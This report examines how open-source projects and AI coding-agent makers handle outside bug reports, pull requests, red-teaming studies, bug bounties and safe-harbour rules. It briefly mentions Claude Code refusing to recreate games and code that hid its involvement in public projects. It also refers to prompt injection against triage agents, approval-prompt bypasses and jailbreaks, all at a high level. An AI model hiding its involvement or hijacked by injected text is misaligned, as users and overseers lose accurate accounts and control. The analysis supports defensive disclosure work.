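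The pilot came six months after the guide, and even with newer tools, many raw findings still needed sorting. The pilot moved much of this work from volunteers to two wealthy companies. But it covered only six projects, and the maintainers still had 99 problems to deal with, as Wolf and Cochran acknowledge in their title.

### Why a public fix can help attackers

Coordinated disclosure is difficult in an open-source project because the fix is a public change to the code, and anyone who studies it can work out what was wrong with the old version. The fix may appear days before the release that contains it, and many users will install that release even later.

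Attackers have always been able to turn public clues about a software flaw into a working attack, but it used to take skill and time. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes the argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, that AI agents can do this work, which makes it less effective to keep flaws secret while they are being repaired. He wants projects to repair flaws and release the repairs faster.

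In a hypothetical example, a project publishes the code for a fix on day 0 and releases the update on day 7, and half of its users have installed it by day 14. An attacker who needs three weeks to develop an attack will find most users protected, but one who needs a day can attack every user for six days before there is an update to install, and half of them are still exposed a week after the release.

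Flaws are also less likely to stay secret if many people can find them independently. Aniszczyk and colleagues point out that disclosure customs developed over 25 years around the speed at which people work. A 90-day delay made sense if a second discovery in that time was unlikely. If a dozen people using the same tool report the same flaw in the same week, a criminal may have found it too, and further secrecy mainly keeps users uninformed.

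Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw all develop their code in public, so the argument applies to them directly. Their short release cycles help. Gemini CLI, for example, releases weekly, so a fix should seldom wait longer than that. Claude Code's version number rose by slightly more than one a day between the source leak and mid-September, and because its source is closed, an attacker cannot simply read the fix. The problem is most worrying for companies that build products on an open harness, such as the vendors of OpenClaw variants, because their customers have to wait for a second company to adopt the fix.

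Fast releases leave less time for testing. Anthropic's reasoning bug got past every check in a product that changed almost daily, and the X.js benchmark found published fixes that did not work. A project can instead prepare the fix in private and publish it with the release, but then outsiders cannot check it beforehand. Outsiders already have trouble finding the fixes behind some of OpenClaw's advisories.

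### Remedies and their costs to openness

Projects have responded by limiting how strangers can contribute. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, notes that the source code remains public while outsiders can submit less and less to the project. Each of the following measures saves maintainers time or protects users, but also excludes some people.

| Measure | Example or proposal | Who may lose by it |
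|---|---|---|
| Only collaborators whom the project has added can propose changes | A setting that GitHub offers maintainers | Newcomers with a good repair |
| Discussion or an invitation must come before any code | Ghostty, an open-source terminal program | People with a small, quick correction |
| No payment for reports | curl | Researchers who live on bounties |
| A deposit with each report | An idea put to Stenberg, who rejected it | People who cannot pay or are not certain they are right |
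| A demonstration of the flaw and, if possible, a proposed repair | Aniszczyk and colleagues' guide | Users who notice a fault but cannot diagnose it |
| Experts check AI findings first | GitHub and Microsoft's pilot | Projects that the sponsors do not choose |
| Faster repairs and releases | Madhavapeddy | Volunteers who need time to review a change |

The deposit would have been the most direct answer to careless reports, because it would have made senders share the burden. Stenberg objected that it conflicted with open-source principles, according to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. LeadDev also reports that maintainers consider the new limits a necessary evil. Many projects could never handle everything strangers might send them, so on this view the limits reflect a shortage of capacity that already existed.

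Requiring a demonstration and a repair is reasonable for security researchers, who can normally provide both, but it suits ordinary users badly. Torvalds told Raymond that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and the rule excludes reports from anyone who can only find the problem. An AI agent can produce a demonstration and a patch in minutes, so over time the rule may exclude more people than AI agents.

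Chiang mainly objects that limits on strangers reduce the volume of submissions but do not solve the problem of trust. The xz backdoor, hidden in a common compression program, and the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through JavaScript packages, were both released through developer accounts that already had permission to publish. Contributors can also fake a good reputation. Chiang concludes that projects lack reviewers and proper control over permissions. The Amazon case supports the point about permissions, because restricting who may open pull requests does not fix a credential with too many rights.

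Such a rule would probably have blocked the pull request to myNetwork, which came from a newly created account. But if the project had let only its own members into the discussion, it would have kept out Demir, the one person who warned the maintainer, along with the attacker's two accounts.

Maintainers can also use AI to sort submissions, and Aniszczyk and colleagues see removing duplicates as one of its most promising uses. HackerOne introduced such tools in early 2026. But a sorting agent reads text from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection, like the issue-labelling agent from which Pillar extracted Google's credentials. A project that adopts automatic sorting should give the agent no access to credentials or code, so that a successful injection can do little more than mislabel a report.

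### How far this applies to commercial agents

Amazon Q is a commercial coding assistant, and OpenClaw is an agent project. The evidence from curl, Matplotlib, OpenSSL and the small project myNetwork concerns general open-source software, much of it the work of volunteers.

Harmful pull requests are a smaller threat to companies that accept no outside code into their products, as with OpenAI's Codex. But refusing outside code does not protect a company whose automated systems act on text that outsiders submit, as Google's did.

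Companies also receive floods of reports, but they can pay people to read them, so they are less likely than volunteers to be overwhelmed. The security news site CyberScoop reported in May 2026 that AI had sharply increased the number of reports companies received about their own products, and that GitHub was tightening its defences. A flood can delay attention to real flaws, though Tracebit's report was slow to get attention even without one.

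Agent makers also have a reason to be more careful than curl about closing reporting channels. One good report is enough to establish a security flaw, and duplicates only add work, but a company needs many complaints to detect a gradual decline in quality. If Anthropic had applied curl's standards to its public tracker in the spring of 2026, it could have dismissed most complaints about Claude Code for lacking a reproducible fault.

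## What maintainers, red-teamers and users say in interviews

About six months after OpenClaw began, GitHub filmed Peter Steinberger and six other maintainers discussing the flood of contributions to the project. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* summarises what they said.

### The OpenClaw maintainers' account

Some contributors opened hundreds of pull requests at once. Josh Lehman said these contributors ran "automated software factories" that searched the project for anything to fix. Three hundred pull requests from one such contributor reflect at most one person's judgement, so the number of pull requests can overstate outside interest.

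AI agents also let people contribute who previously couldn't. Vincent Koc, chief architect at the OpenClaw Foundation, said, without giving a figure, that a good proportion of the first-time pull requests that maintainers merged came from non-developers who had a specific problem. Maintainers often rewrote or finished these changes themselves, in effect treating imperfect code as a useful bug report. This keeps the project open to people who notice faults but cannot fix them, though it takes up maintainers' time.

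The maintainers can no longer tell much about a contributor from the number of contributions, so they look at the transcript of the person's conversation with the agent, screenshots, test results and an explanation of the change. Steinberger does not mind if an agent wrote the code, but says "we care if you actually thought about this feature". Screenshots are the weakest evidence. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), a study of how AI-generated contributions affect open projects, quotes a complaint about fake screenshots of an interface that did not exist. Transcripts are more informative, but they may contain private code that a contributor cannot share.

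OpenClaw had given contributors badges for merged pull requests, and maintainers took these as a sign of trustworthiness. Koc said people copied other contributors' pull requests to collect merges and build credibility. The maintainers had to work out which version was the original. Steinberger described a company that used an automated pull request to advertise its product.

### Why safer defaults drew complaints

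Users complained when the maintainers tightened the limits on the agent's workspace, but loosening them risked security incidents. Users run into the limits every day, while nobody notices the attacks the limits prevent.

OpenClaw users wanted a more powerful agent but also worried about what it could reach, which helps explain the split. For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw by the value that mattered most in each. Autonomy was the most common, at 19.9%, just ahead of dependability. Many users kept giving the agent more access, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. Users got what they wanted 77.3% of the time in posts about autonomy and related values, but only 44.4% of the time in posts about security, privacy and control over access.

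The people who posted did not seem to dislike human control as such. Fewer than 3% of the posts concerned approvals and other points where a person can step in, but 67.7% of these described a value that the agent had satisfied, compared with 54.6% of all posts. The complaints may have been more about limits that stop a task than about being asked for approval. Ma and colleagues counted posts rather than people, so a few prolific users could have influenced these percentages.

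### Red-teamers who seldom meet users

Many company red-teamers have little contact with users. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. They recruited through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked participants to suggest others. The group included company staff, contractors and five university researchers. Two of the 17 were women, and more than half had under a year's experience. The first two interviews were trials, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes. The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

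Few of the red-teamers used research about users. When Ren and colleagues asked them whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers, such as teenagers or the customers of a shopping site. One company brought in users, but it picked aggressive ones and had them play attackers.

Expert advice did not fully substitute for feedback from users. A participant who worked on a therapy chatbot said psychologists had advised the team, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when the AI gave them a standard psychological questionnaire, so the team had to shorten it.

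Red-teaming also tended to come late. Eleven participants said it started after the developers had built the software, when a serious finding could mean expensive changes. One red-teamer's manager hinted on the fifth day of a test that the defending team should win. Another red-teamer's group found a weakness in the basic design of a weather-prediction system, and furious leaders ordered the group to stop attacking.

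Ren and colleagues did not trace what happens to reports from outside a company. But a company's testers cannot turn users' complaints into tests for the next version if they never read them. A report that calls for a redesign is also likely to meet the same resistance whether it comes from outside or inside the company, and an outsider may never learn why nothing happened.

Developers of commercial coding agents have some advantages in responding to outside reports. Claude Code changes almost daily, so a report that misses one release can still inform the next, and removing a line from a system prompt takes little work. Users can also sometimes reach engineers directly, but the engineers still have to believe the report. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, personally answered Stella Laurenzo's report of the spring decline but closed it while a serious bug remained.

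### How a report gains weight inside a company

Wesley Deng, then a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, led several studies of user auditing, in which ordinary users test an AI system with varied inputs and report harmful results. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), Deng, Guo and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine companies whose products included search engines and recommendation systems. The study predates today's coding agents.

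Five of the 12 interviewees used complaints from users to win arguments with colleagues. One worked with engineers who were confident in their model and rarely talked to researchers. Those engineers became willing to talk after hearing what users had experienced.

All 12 practitioners said they needed figures, not just stories, to persuade managers and colleagues. A product manager told one practitioner, who could offer only "a complex story", that this was "distracting and counterproductive". Laurenzo's report included both complaints and counts from thousands of sessions, which may help explain why Cherny replied within four days.

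Laurenzo's position as a senior director at AMD may also have helped. Eight of the practitioners said that companies put some users' concerns ahead of others'. One admitted that a large group from a major research institute would take priority over a single user from a community college, and called this "yelling power". Her case therefore doesn't show how much her evidence mattered apart from her job.

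Six practitioners worried about bad publicity. One recalled users who had looked for the worst output they could find and posted it on social media instead of reporting it to the company. Another said a user audit report "would be extremely useful if it only goes to us". Keeping reports private spares a company embarrassment but prevents other users from building on them.

### What users notice and what companies can use

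In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website where users can test an image generator, compare its results, report problems and discuss one another's reports. In a trial, 45 students at a US university filed 164 reports. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they found that those for "Indian people" were much better in quality. The student called this unfair to "people like me who come from Pakistan", and a developer without that background could easily have missed it.

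In an earlier trial, 11 people aged 18 to 80 found more when they tested places they had lived or jobs they knew, but most did this only after the researchers told them to. With a coding agent, the relevant experience is often how a person works. Simon Willison could tell that what Anthropic called a "corner case" was ordinary because he had 11 idle sessions open.

All 11 participants in the earlier trial also struggled to explain what was wrong with an image. The website's form therefore asks what the user saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a corrected result would look like. Dozens of the students' reports were still hard to interpret, perhaps because the form did not ask how someone would use the image.

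The practitioners wanted someone to verify reports before they acted on them, but a majority vote can reject a good report. Deng, Wang and colleagues asked 84 online workers to check the reports. On average, about 80% understood why the reporter saw harm. In a few cases most workers did not, possibly because few of them belonged to the affected group, although the whole research team did. Ranking issues by votes on a public tracker has a similar weakness, since a serious fault in a rare setup will attract few votes.

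In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied AI shopping assistants with 71 students and four practitioners who evaluated AI in e-commerce. The practitioners wanted to know what the testers had covered and to rerun successful attacks after a repair. Because an agent's results vary between runs, if the attack fails once after a repair, that does not prove the repair worked.

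| What to include with a report or proposed fix | How it helps | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, why it was harmful and to whom | Developers can understand the complaint | Practitioners interviewed for *WeAudit* |
| How severe the harm seemed | Developers can decide what to fix first | Some of the same practitioners |
| What the testers covered, including tests that found nothing | A gap in testing does not look like safety | Practitioners interviewed by Park and colleagues |
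| The exact sequence of inputs | Developers can repeat the test after a repair | The same practitioners |
| The agent's transcript and proof of testing | Maintainers can see whether the contributor understood the change | OpenClaw's maintainers |

AI can help people write longer reports, but they may put less thought into them. In the shopping study, the median report was 52 words with AI help and 16 without. Students submitted 150 of 160 AI drafts unedited, and one said, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

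AI help also raised the average share of attacks that the students judged successful from 4.0% to 14.2%. Part of that rise may have occurred because an AI detector assessed the conversations for them and influenced their judgement. The detector flagged failures in 275 of 310 exchanges, while the students counted only 51 successful attacks.

### Who takes part

Students from one or two classrooms don't represent an agent's users well, and none of these studies counted who reports faults in Claude Code or Codex. To report a fault on a public tracker, a user needs a GitHub account, usually enough English to describe a technical problem, and the confidence to do it in public. Agents can lower some of these barriers by drafting or translating a report, as they already help OpenClaw's non-developers write code.

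Companies also struggle to recruit the people they need. Six of the 12 practitioners interviewed in 2022 relied heavily on personal networks or existing relationships with users to find them. One practitioner's American company had few Asian employees and had trouble finding Japanese and Korean users to judge its labels for a sea whose name the two countries dispute.

The same gaps affect the prompts that companies reuse in their tests. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate collections of these prompts for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). They concluded that practitioners tended to leave out who the user was and the context of use when they thought about risk. They also cited earlier research that found that institutions in richer countries create most of these collections, largely in English.

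Adding testers does not guarantee that they will examine different problems. In the *WeAudit* trial, race and gender made up 69% of the labels students used for affected groups, even though the website highlighted neglected topics.

Some developers fill the gaps with imaginary users. Deng, Jha and colleagues found in *PersonaTeaming* (2026) that an AI attacker could succeed more often if it took on a persona, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. They acknowledge that such personas only approximate real people. A practitioner in the 2022 interviews had tried personas written by colleagues and found them "basically what we imagined".

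### Unpaid work and what volunteers gain

Students in the *WeAudit* trial tried an average of five sets of prompts for each report they filed. One practitioner thought it unfair to pay only for the reports, but did not want to pay people who pretended to explore. All 12 practitioners in the 2022 study paid their user auditors, but one team dropped a plan to reward good feedback because it could not define "quality". Bug bounties avoid the problem by paying only for valid findings, so researchers are not paid for unsuccessful searches.

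Companies also gain from work they do not pay for. Ben Vanik analyzed his session logs because his team's work was suffering, and Anthropic benefited from the analysis. Open-source software has long depended on such contributions. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports an estimate that firms would spend 3.5 times more on software without open source, though most users never pay for it. The Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in only $2.4 million in 2024. These figures concern software in general, so they do not show how much AI companies save through outside testing.

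Searching for harmful content can also harm testers' mental health. Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study gave red-teamers no formal psychological support. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) warns that confidentiality agreements may also keep testers from discussing what they have seen, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that research on their mental health is limited. People who report failed code edits rarely face this problem, but a company that asks the public to look for violent or degrading output exposes them to the same risk, possibly with even less support.

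Volunteers can get something in return. Non-developers who helped with OpenClaw got fixes for problems that bothered them. Koc turned to security work after Steinberger ignored him, and now has a senior post at the foundation. Steinberger's project led to a job at OpenAI. Auditing can also be educational. Of the 17 students who answered a survey four months after the *WeAudit* trial, 15 said the trial had changed their awareness of how generative AI can cause harm.

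Contributors do receive these rewards, but unevenly. Only a few of OpenClaw's nearly 2,000 contributors can have found jobs through the project. A better tool is a fairer reward because every user gets it, as long as they can keep using it. Volunteers who improved Gemini CLI kept the right to copy its code, but many lost the free service that had made it useful to them.

### Who agrees to an interview

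Practitioners are often reluctant to discuss flaws in their employers' products. For the 2022 study, 25 people completed a screening form, 18 qualified and 12 took part. All 12 had already tried involving users in audits, so they were probably more interested in users' reports than most of their colleagues. Ren and colleagues recruited partly from participants' own contacts, who may have had similar experiences and complaints. Red-teamers said some managers wanted the defenders to win, but those managers might have described the same tests differently.

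OpenClaw's maintainers have an interest in making their project look well run. GitHub published the interview and hosts the project, and the article's last lesson praises a GitHub security fund that OpenClaw took part in. The maintainers' admissions are more convincing than their praise, since they gain little by revealing that people gamed their badges or that users disliked their security limits. The article includes nobody whose pull request OpenClaw rejected, so it gives only the maintainers' view of how welcoming the project is.

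## What companies invite, pay for and refuse

OpenAI welcomed bug reports, feature requests and pull requests when it released Codex CLI in 2025. By about September 2026, it was refusing all outside code but had started paying for reports of some kinds of harm that its agents can cause. Anthropic and Google have also set rules on what outsiders may send them and what they will pay for. These rules influence which faults outsiders look for, since few people will spend long on a fix that the company won't read.

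### How Codex closed to outside code

OpenAI has restricted outside code contributions to Codex in stages. OpenAI's *Contributing* (August 2025) gave priority to fixes for bugs and security flaws. On 26 January 2026, OpenAI made outside code invitation-only. Under its *Updated contribution guidelines*, a Codex team member could invite a pull request for an important, well-understood problem if the contributor's approach matched the team's own. The team would close uninvited pull requests without review. OpenAI's *Contributing* for version 0.152.0 no longer provides for invitations.

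OpenAI considers it harder to understand a problem and choose a solution than to write the code, especially when Codex helps write it. Many contributors did not know how their change would affect the rest of Codex or what the team planned to build next, and reviewing their work could take longer than writing the fix. The company therefore asks outsiders for reproduction steps, logs and root-cause analyses, but only staff can fix the faults they report.

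This arrangement sometimes works as intended. In February 2026, an OpenAI engineer fixed a fault in how Codex builds its tests and credited an unnamed outside contributor with finding it.

The drawing tool tldraw also began rejecting all outside pull requests in January, and the web browser Ladybird stopped taking public ones in June, according to *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026). *AI Slopageddon and the Open-Source Contribution Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) calls it ironic that Codex joined them, because Codex helps people produce the kind of contribution that overwhelmed other maintainers. However, OpenAI does not list AI-written code among its reasons, and its complaint about missing context would apply equally to a careful human programmer.

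OpenAI's complaint that outside pull requests often dealt with low-priority faults, or ones that affected few users, is harder to accept. That is a good reason for staff not to spend time on these faults, but it is also why volunteers wrote fixes, since the few people affected may be the only ones who care enough to do so. They can now describe a fault in detail, but OpenAI decides whether anyone fixes it. If coding has become as easy as the company suggests, it could fix more of these minor faults itself. It probably lacks the staff time to decide on changes and check them, and outside code takes up that time.

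### Whether the right to copy the code is enough

The Apache 2.0 licence lets users repair their own copy of Codex CLI without asking OpenAI, but keeping that copy up to date is difficult. One fork had fallen 2,709 changes behind OpenAI's version. Software can merge most such changes automatically, but a person has to step in when OpenAI has altered the same lines as the repair. A company with its own engineers may find this worthwhile, but it is a lot of upkeep for a single user who wants to fix one irritating fault.

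A repaired copy also helps only the people who find it and trust it. The licence therefore lets users fix the fault for themselves, but not in the product that other people use. A working fork can still strengthen a bug report, since OpenAI invites outsiders to suggest approaches to a fix.

### The rules for Gemini CLI and Claude Code

Google still accepts outside code for Gemini CLI, with conditions. On the day that OpenAI made contributions to Codex invitation-only, Google was due to start requiring every pull request to refer to an existing issue. In *Help improve Gemini CLI by contributing to "help wanted" issues*, bdmorgan also promised priority to contributors who worked on issues maintainers had marked "help wanted", of which 132 were open. One reader replied that this implicitly promised a review within a reasonable time.

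Google automatically closes pull requests that have no linked issue. A contributor can reserve up to three "help wanted" issues at once and must sign an agreement that lets Google use and redistribute the code, though the contributor keeps the copyright. These rules prevent some of the wasted work that OpenAI complained about, because contributors discuss a change before they write the code. But the rules gave volunteers no say when Google replaced Gemini CLI with the closed-source Antigravity CLI.

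Anthropic invites bug reports in Claude Code's README but does not mention code contributions there. Outsiders still submit them. *anthropics/claude-code*, a page on Good First Issue, an index for new contributors, counted 22 outside pull requests in 30 days in the autumn of 2026, of which Anthropic accepted 14. The repository does not contain the program's source code, so these were presumably changes to plugins, scripts or documentation.

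| | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders propose changes to the program? | No | Yes, if they link to an issue | No, because the source is closed |
| Can they report bugs in public? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can they repair and share their own copy? | Yes | Yes | No |

On its open-source components page, OpenAI still invites people to "contribute improvements", so a newcomer who reads only that page could write a pull request that the team will not accept.

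### What happens to the reports

A company that accepts reports instead of code has to act on them. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (Haque, 2026) examines reports from people who have trouble seeing or reading what an agent displays. One Codex user who relied on a screen reader, which reads on-screen text aloud, could not tell when the agent had finished and kept copying the output into another program to hear what had changed. Such faults affect a minority of users, so they show how companies treat the kind of problem that OpenAI considers too minor for outside pull requests.

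Haque searched public trackers and a forum for relevant words and had three language models classify the 2,652 results. All three labeled 600 of them as being about visual accessibility. In a manual check of 50 of these, 47 clearly were. The table covers the four products with GitHub trackers, including Copilot, which GitHub makes, and OpenCode, an independent open-source agent. The "completed" column combines two of Haque's percentages.

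| Product | Reports | Closed | Closed as "completed", out of all reports | Maintainer took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in VS Code | 122 | about 87% | about 57% | 66.4% |
| OpenCode | 57 | 84.2% | about 49% | 19.3% |
| Claude Code | 263 | about 87% | about 10% | 4.2% |
| Codex | 71 | 33.8% | about 23% | 2.8% |

Claude Code and Copilot had the same share of reports closed, but automated accounts closed 73.8% of all Claude Code reports, while people closed most of Copilot's. Two-thirds of Codex's reports remained open, yet a larger share were marked "completed" than for Claude Code, although that label does not prove that anyone fixed the fault.

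Maintainers visibly took part in only two of the 71 Codex discussions, although OpenAI says it values outsiders' analysis. Employees may have read other discussions without commenting, and Haque's method can miss staff who keep their link to the company private on GitHub. But a user who spends hours on a root-cause analysis and gets no reply can't tell whether anyone read it, and has little reason to write another.

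*Claude Code Issue Tracker* (azkore, 2026) describes how Anthropic's software closes reports about Claude Code. azkore, a pseudonymous user, had Claude research and write the analysis in March 2026, so it needs some caution, but the rules come from files that anyone can read. The software looks for duplicates of each new report. If it suggests one, it closes the report three days later unless the person who filed it objects, and locks the discussion a week after that. A user who still has the problem must file a new report, which the software may close as a duplicate of the locked one.

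Some automation is unavoidable. The tracker was receiving about 2,000 issues a week. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 333 hours, the full working week of about eight people. Anthropic could afford eight people, but they would have no time left to investigate the issues. Software made an estimated 49% to 71% of all closures, and that share is therefore not alarming in itself.

Locking the reports does more harm, because it scatters evidence. Users filed at least 12 issues saying that names they had given to sessions later vanished from the list of sessions to resume. Several users traced the cause and proposed repairs. Over two months, no known Anthropic employee replied on any of the 12, although one promised on a related issue to raise the reports with the team. One user said that a new version had fixed the fault and that another version, about three hours later, had brought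 it back. Someone reading a single locked report would see little of this history. A gradual decline in quality would be even harder to recognise from separate, locked complaints.

Issues on Google's tracker take longer to close than these rules suggest. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of agent harnesses, found that the Gemini CLI project had closed 81.8% of its issues, in a median of 10.84 days, and that its backlog had settled at around 1,800 issues.

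### OpenAI's bounty for harmful agents

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of faults that can cause harm even if they are not security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. Outsiders can report prompt injection that makes someone else's agent leak sensitive information or do something harmful. They can also report an agent that performs forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's own website, or any other harmful action by an agent if the harm is plausible and material. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to bypass its account restrictions.

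SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists Codex among the products covered and gives the maximum reward as $7,500. OpenAI decides what to pay, and to earn the maximum a researcher must show a serious fault that occurs consistently and recommend clear steps to deal with it.

Attacks with planted text must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. Agents behave differently from run to run, so this sensibly saves staff from investigating chance results. But an attack that works much less often can still be dangerous. If it works 10% of the time, it will hijack about ten of every 100 agents that read the planted text. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so it would only just have qualified.

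Testers also need to make enough attempts to establish the rate, but OpenAI's announcement does not specify a number. In tests of ten attempts each, an attack with a true success rate of 40% will still succeed five or more times in 37% of tests, and one with a true rate of 60% will succeed fewer than five times in 17%. Results from 50 or 100 attempts are much harder for OpenAI to dispute, though each attempt takes time and money.

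OpenAI does not pay for jailbreaks, which are prompts that cause a model to break its rules, under this public programme, but it runs private campaigns for some of them. For example, researchers must apply to join its bounty for biological risks and sign a confidentiality agreement (OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty*).

The maximum reward is a poor guide to what finders usually receive. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had rewarded two findings within days of the launch, at an average of $500. OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 417 findings, with an average of $590.95 over the previous three months. The acceptance rate can't be calculated from these figures because they don't include the number of reports submitted.

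### What Anthropic and Google pay for

Anthropic closed its older, unpaid reporting programme in May 2026 and sent everyone to its paid bounty, which covers faults in the company's code and infrastructure (Anthropic, 2026). Under the rules of 7 May, Anthropic pays only the first person to report a fault, and pays once for several faults with the same cause. It may close unproven reports from scanners or AI tools as not applicable.

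Two of the rules particularly affect people who test Claude Code. If a user lets the program edit files in the current folder without asking and other software then runs those files, Anthropic holds the user responsible and does not count this as a vulnerability. The company was also working on a general fix for bypasses of the prompt that asks users to approve commands, and expected to close many new reports of these as duplicates. That is reasonable if the fix works, but someone whose new bypass is closed as a duplicate gets no payment and can't check beforehand that the fix will cover it.

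Anthropic may pay the finder $100 for a report that leads it only to add a warning about a risk to its documentation. This is the closest the programme comes to paying for criticism of a design, because a researcher can earn it by showing that users misunderstand a risk, even if the product stays the same.

Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) from this bounty, though it accepts reports of them by email. A separate programme pays for some model-safety findings. Researchers must apply to join and must sign a confidentiality agreement, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

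Google offered larger rewards when it launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek reported that Google would pay up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in its most important products. The coding agent Jules was in the second of three tiers. According to heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug*, particularly dangerous attacks could earn up to $30,000, and Google had already paid over $430,000 for AI reports. The bounty did not cover making Gemini hallucinate or look stupid.

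Google refuses to pay for jailbreaks. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that they usually affect only the user who attempts them, and that the company finds it hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same, which it must do if only the first person to report one gets paid. Gray Swan's competition also had difficulty identifying duplicates.

These exclusions are common in the industry. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study, reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. Just over a third of the companies had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 48 mentioned AI faults. Among the policies that took a position on a given type of fault, 10 of 14 accepted reports of prompt injection, 10 of 22 accepted harmful or insecure output, three of 11 accepted jailbreaks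 and one of seven accepted hallucinations. Companies that excluded faults argued that the behaviour was expected, had no measurable effect on security, or did not recur reliably.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 reported AI incidents and found that most incidents concerned unsafe content. The companies paid mainly for reports of technical flaws, while much of the harm that reached the public came from faults they had excluded. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because incident databases depend heavily on what journalists notice, and an offensive answer is easier to write a story about than a stolen key.

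### Faults that earn nothing

None of these bounties is designed to pay for reports that a product's quality has declined. Stella Laurenzo's report on Claude Code helped expose real faults, but it described no vulnerability that Anthropic's bounty would cover. A bounty rewards the first person to prove a flaw, so it does not suit a regression that becomes clear only from many complaints.

The cost of proof is another obstacle. By Bjarnason and colleagues' calculation, detecting a two-point change would take about 4,500 attempts. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents each, these would cost $2,250, nearly four times the average payment from OpenAI's security bounty. Testers would also need results from before the change, so they would have to start paying before there was anything to find. Few people would do this for a reward paid afterwards, but a company could fund the tests in advance or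 give outside testers free use of the product.

Disputed design choices fit bounty programmes even less well. Anthropic had chosen both Claude Code's refusal to recreate games and the code that hid its involvement in public projects. Under a bounty, the company would judge whether its own decision was a fault, and it would probably decide that it wasn't. OpenAI's programme, however, may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. That could cover a dangerous default setting, but it is unlikely to cover a rule that is only annoying.

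People report faults for reasons other than money, as Laurenzo's case shows. But a professional researcher with a week to spare has good reason to look for ways to hijack an agent rather than for a slow decline in its quality, so paid searches will tend to miss the faults that most Claude Code and Codex users encounter.

### Lawsuits, bans and safe harbour

Uninvited testers depend on the company's goodwill, because they need an account to use a hosted model and the company can close it without going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, by three academics (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. It pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but had not yet done the same for those who study AI safety.

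In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. This does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing an account. An agent can also do harm without anyone breaking into a computer. CyberScoop describes a newer effort by HackerOne as an attempt to offer similar protection to people who study AI systems, including their unintended behaviour.

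HackerOne (2026) introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January. It is a standard statement that authorises good-faith testing of a company's AI systems and promises legal protection, but it applies only if the company adopts it. It supplements the platform's earlier Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which covers security research in general. Neither protects a researcher who demands money for keeping quiet, since HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* gives extortion as an example of bad faith.

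HackerOne's records marked Anthropic's old unpaid programme as covered by the Gold Standard. The entries for both safe harbours are blank for the paid bounty that replaced it. That does not mean Anthropic refused either one, but researchers have to rely on the company's own wording. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow its policy. It makes no equivalent promise about their accounts, so a researcher who keeps to the rules has some protection against a lawsuit but less against the ban that Klyman and colleagues worried about.

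By 2024, OpenAI had taken a broader approach, paying nothing for reports about its models' behaviour but extending its safe harbour to research on the models that followed its policy. Across the industry, Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI faults and 18% of those that did not. Companies that had thought about AI reports were evidently more likely to have considered the people who send them, though the difference may simply reflect longer policies at large companies with more lawyers.

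Protection from lawsuits does not ensure that a report reaches everyone who needs it. In *Safe harbor and the future of AI flaw reporting*, Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, also called for shared reporting systems and coordinated disclosure. Coordination would help with an attack like "Friendly Fire", which worked on both Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic's policy makes coordination somewhat easier because the company promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations.

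The same policy gives Anthropic considerable control over publication. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to reveal nothing until they have its written confirmation. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to act promptly, but sets no deadline for a fix. The safe harbour applies only to people who follow the policy, so a researcher who published after a fixed delay, as Johann Rehberger did, could lose it if Anthropic had not given confirmation. If Anthropic never confirmed, the researcher could warn the public only by risking that legal protection.

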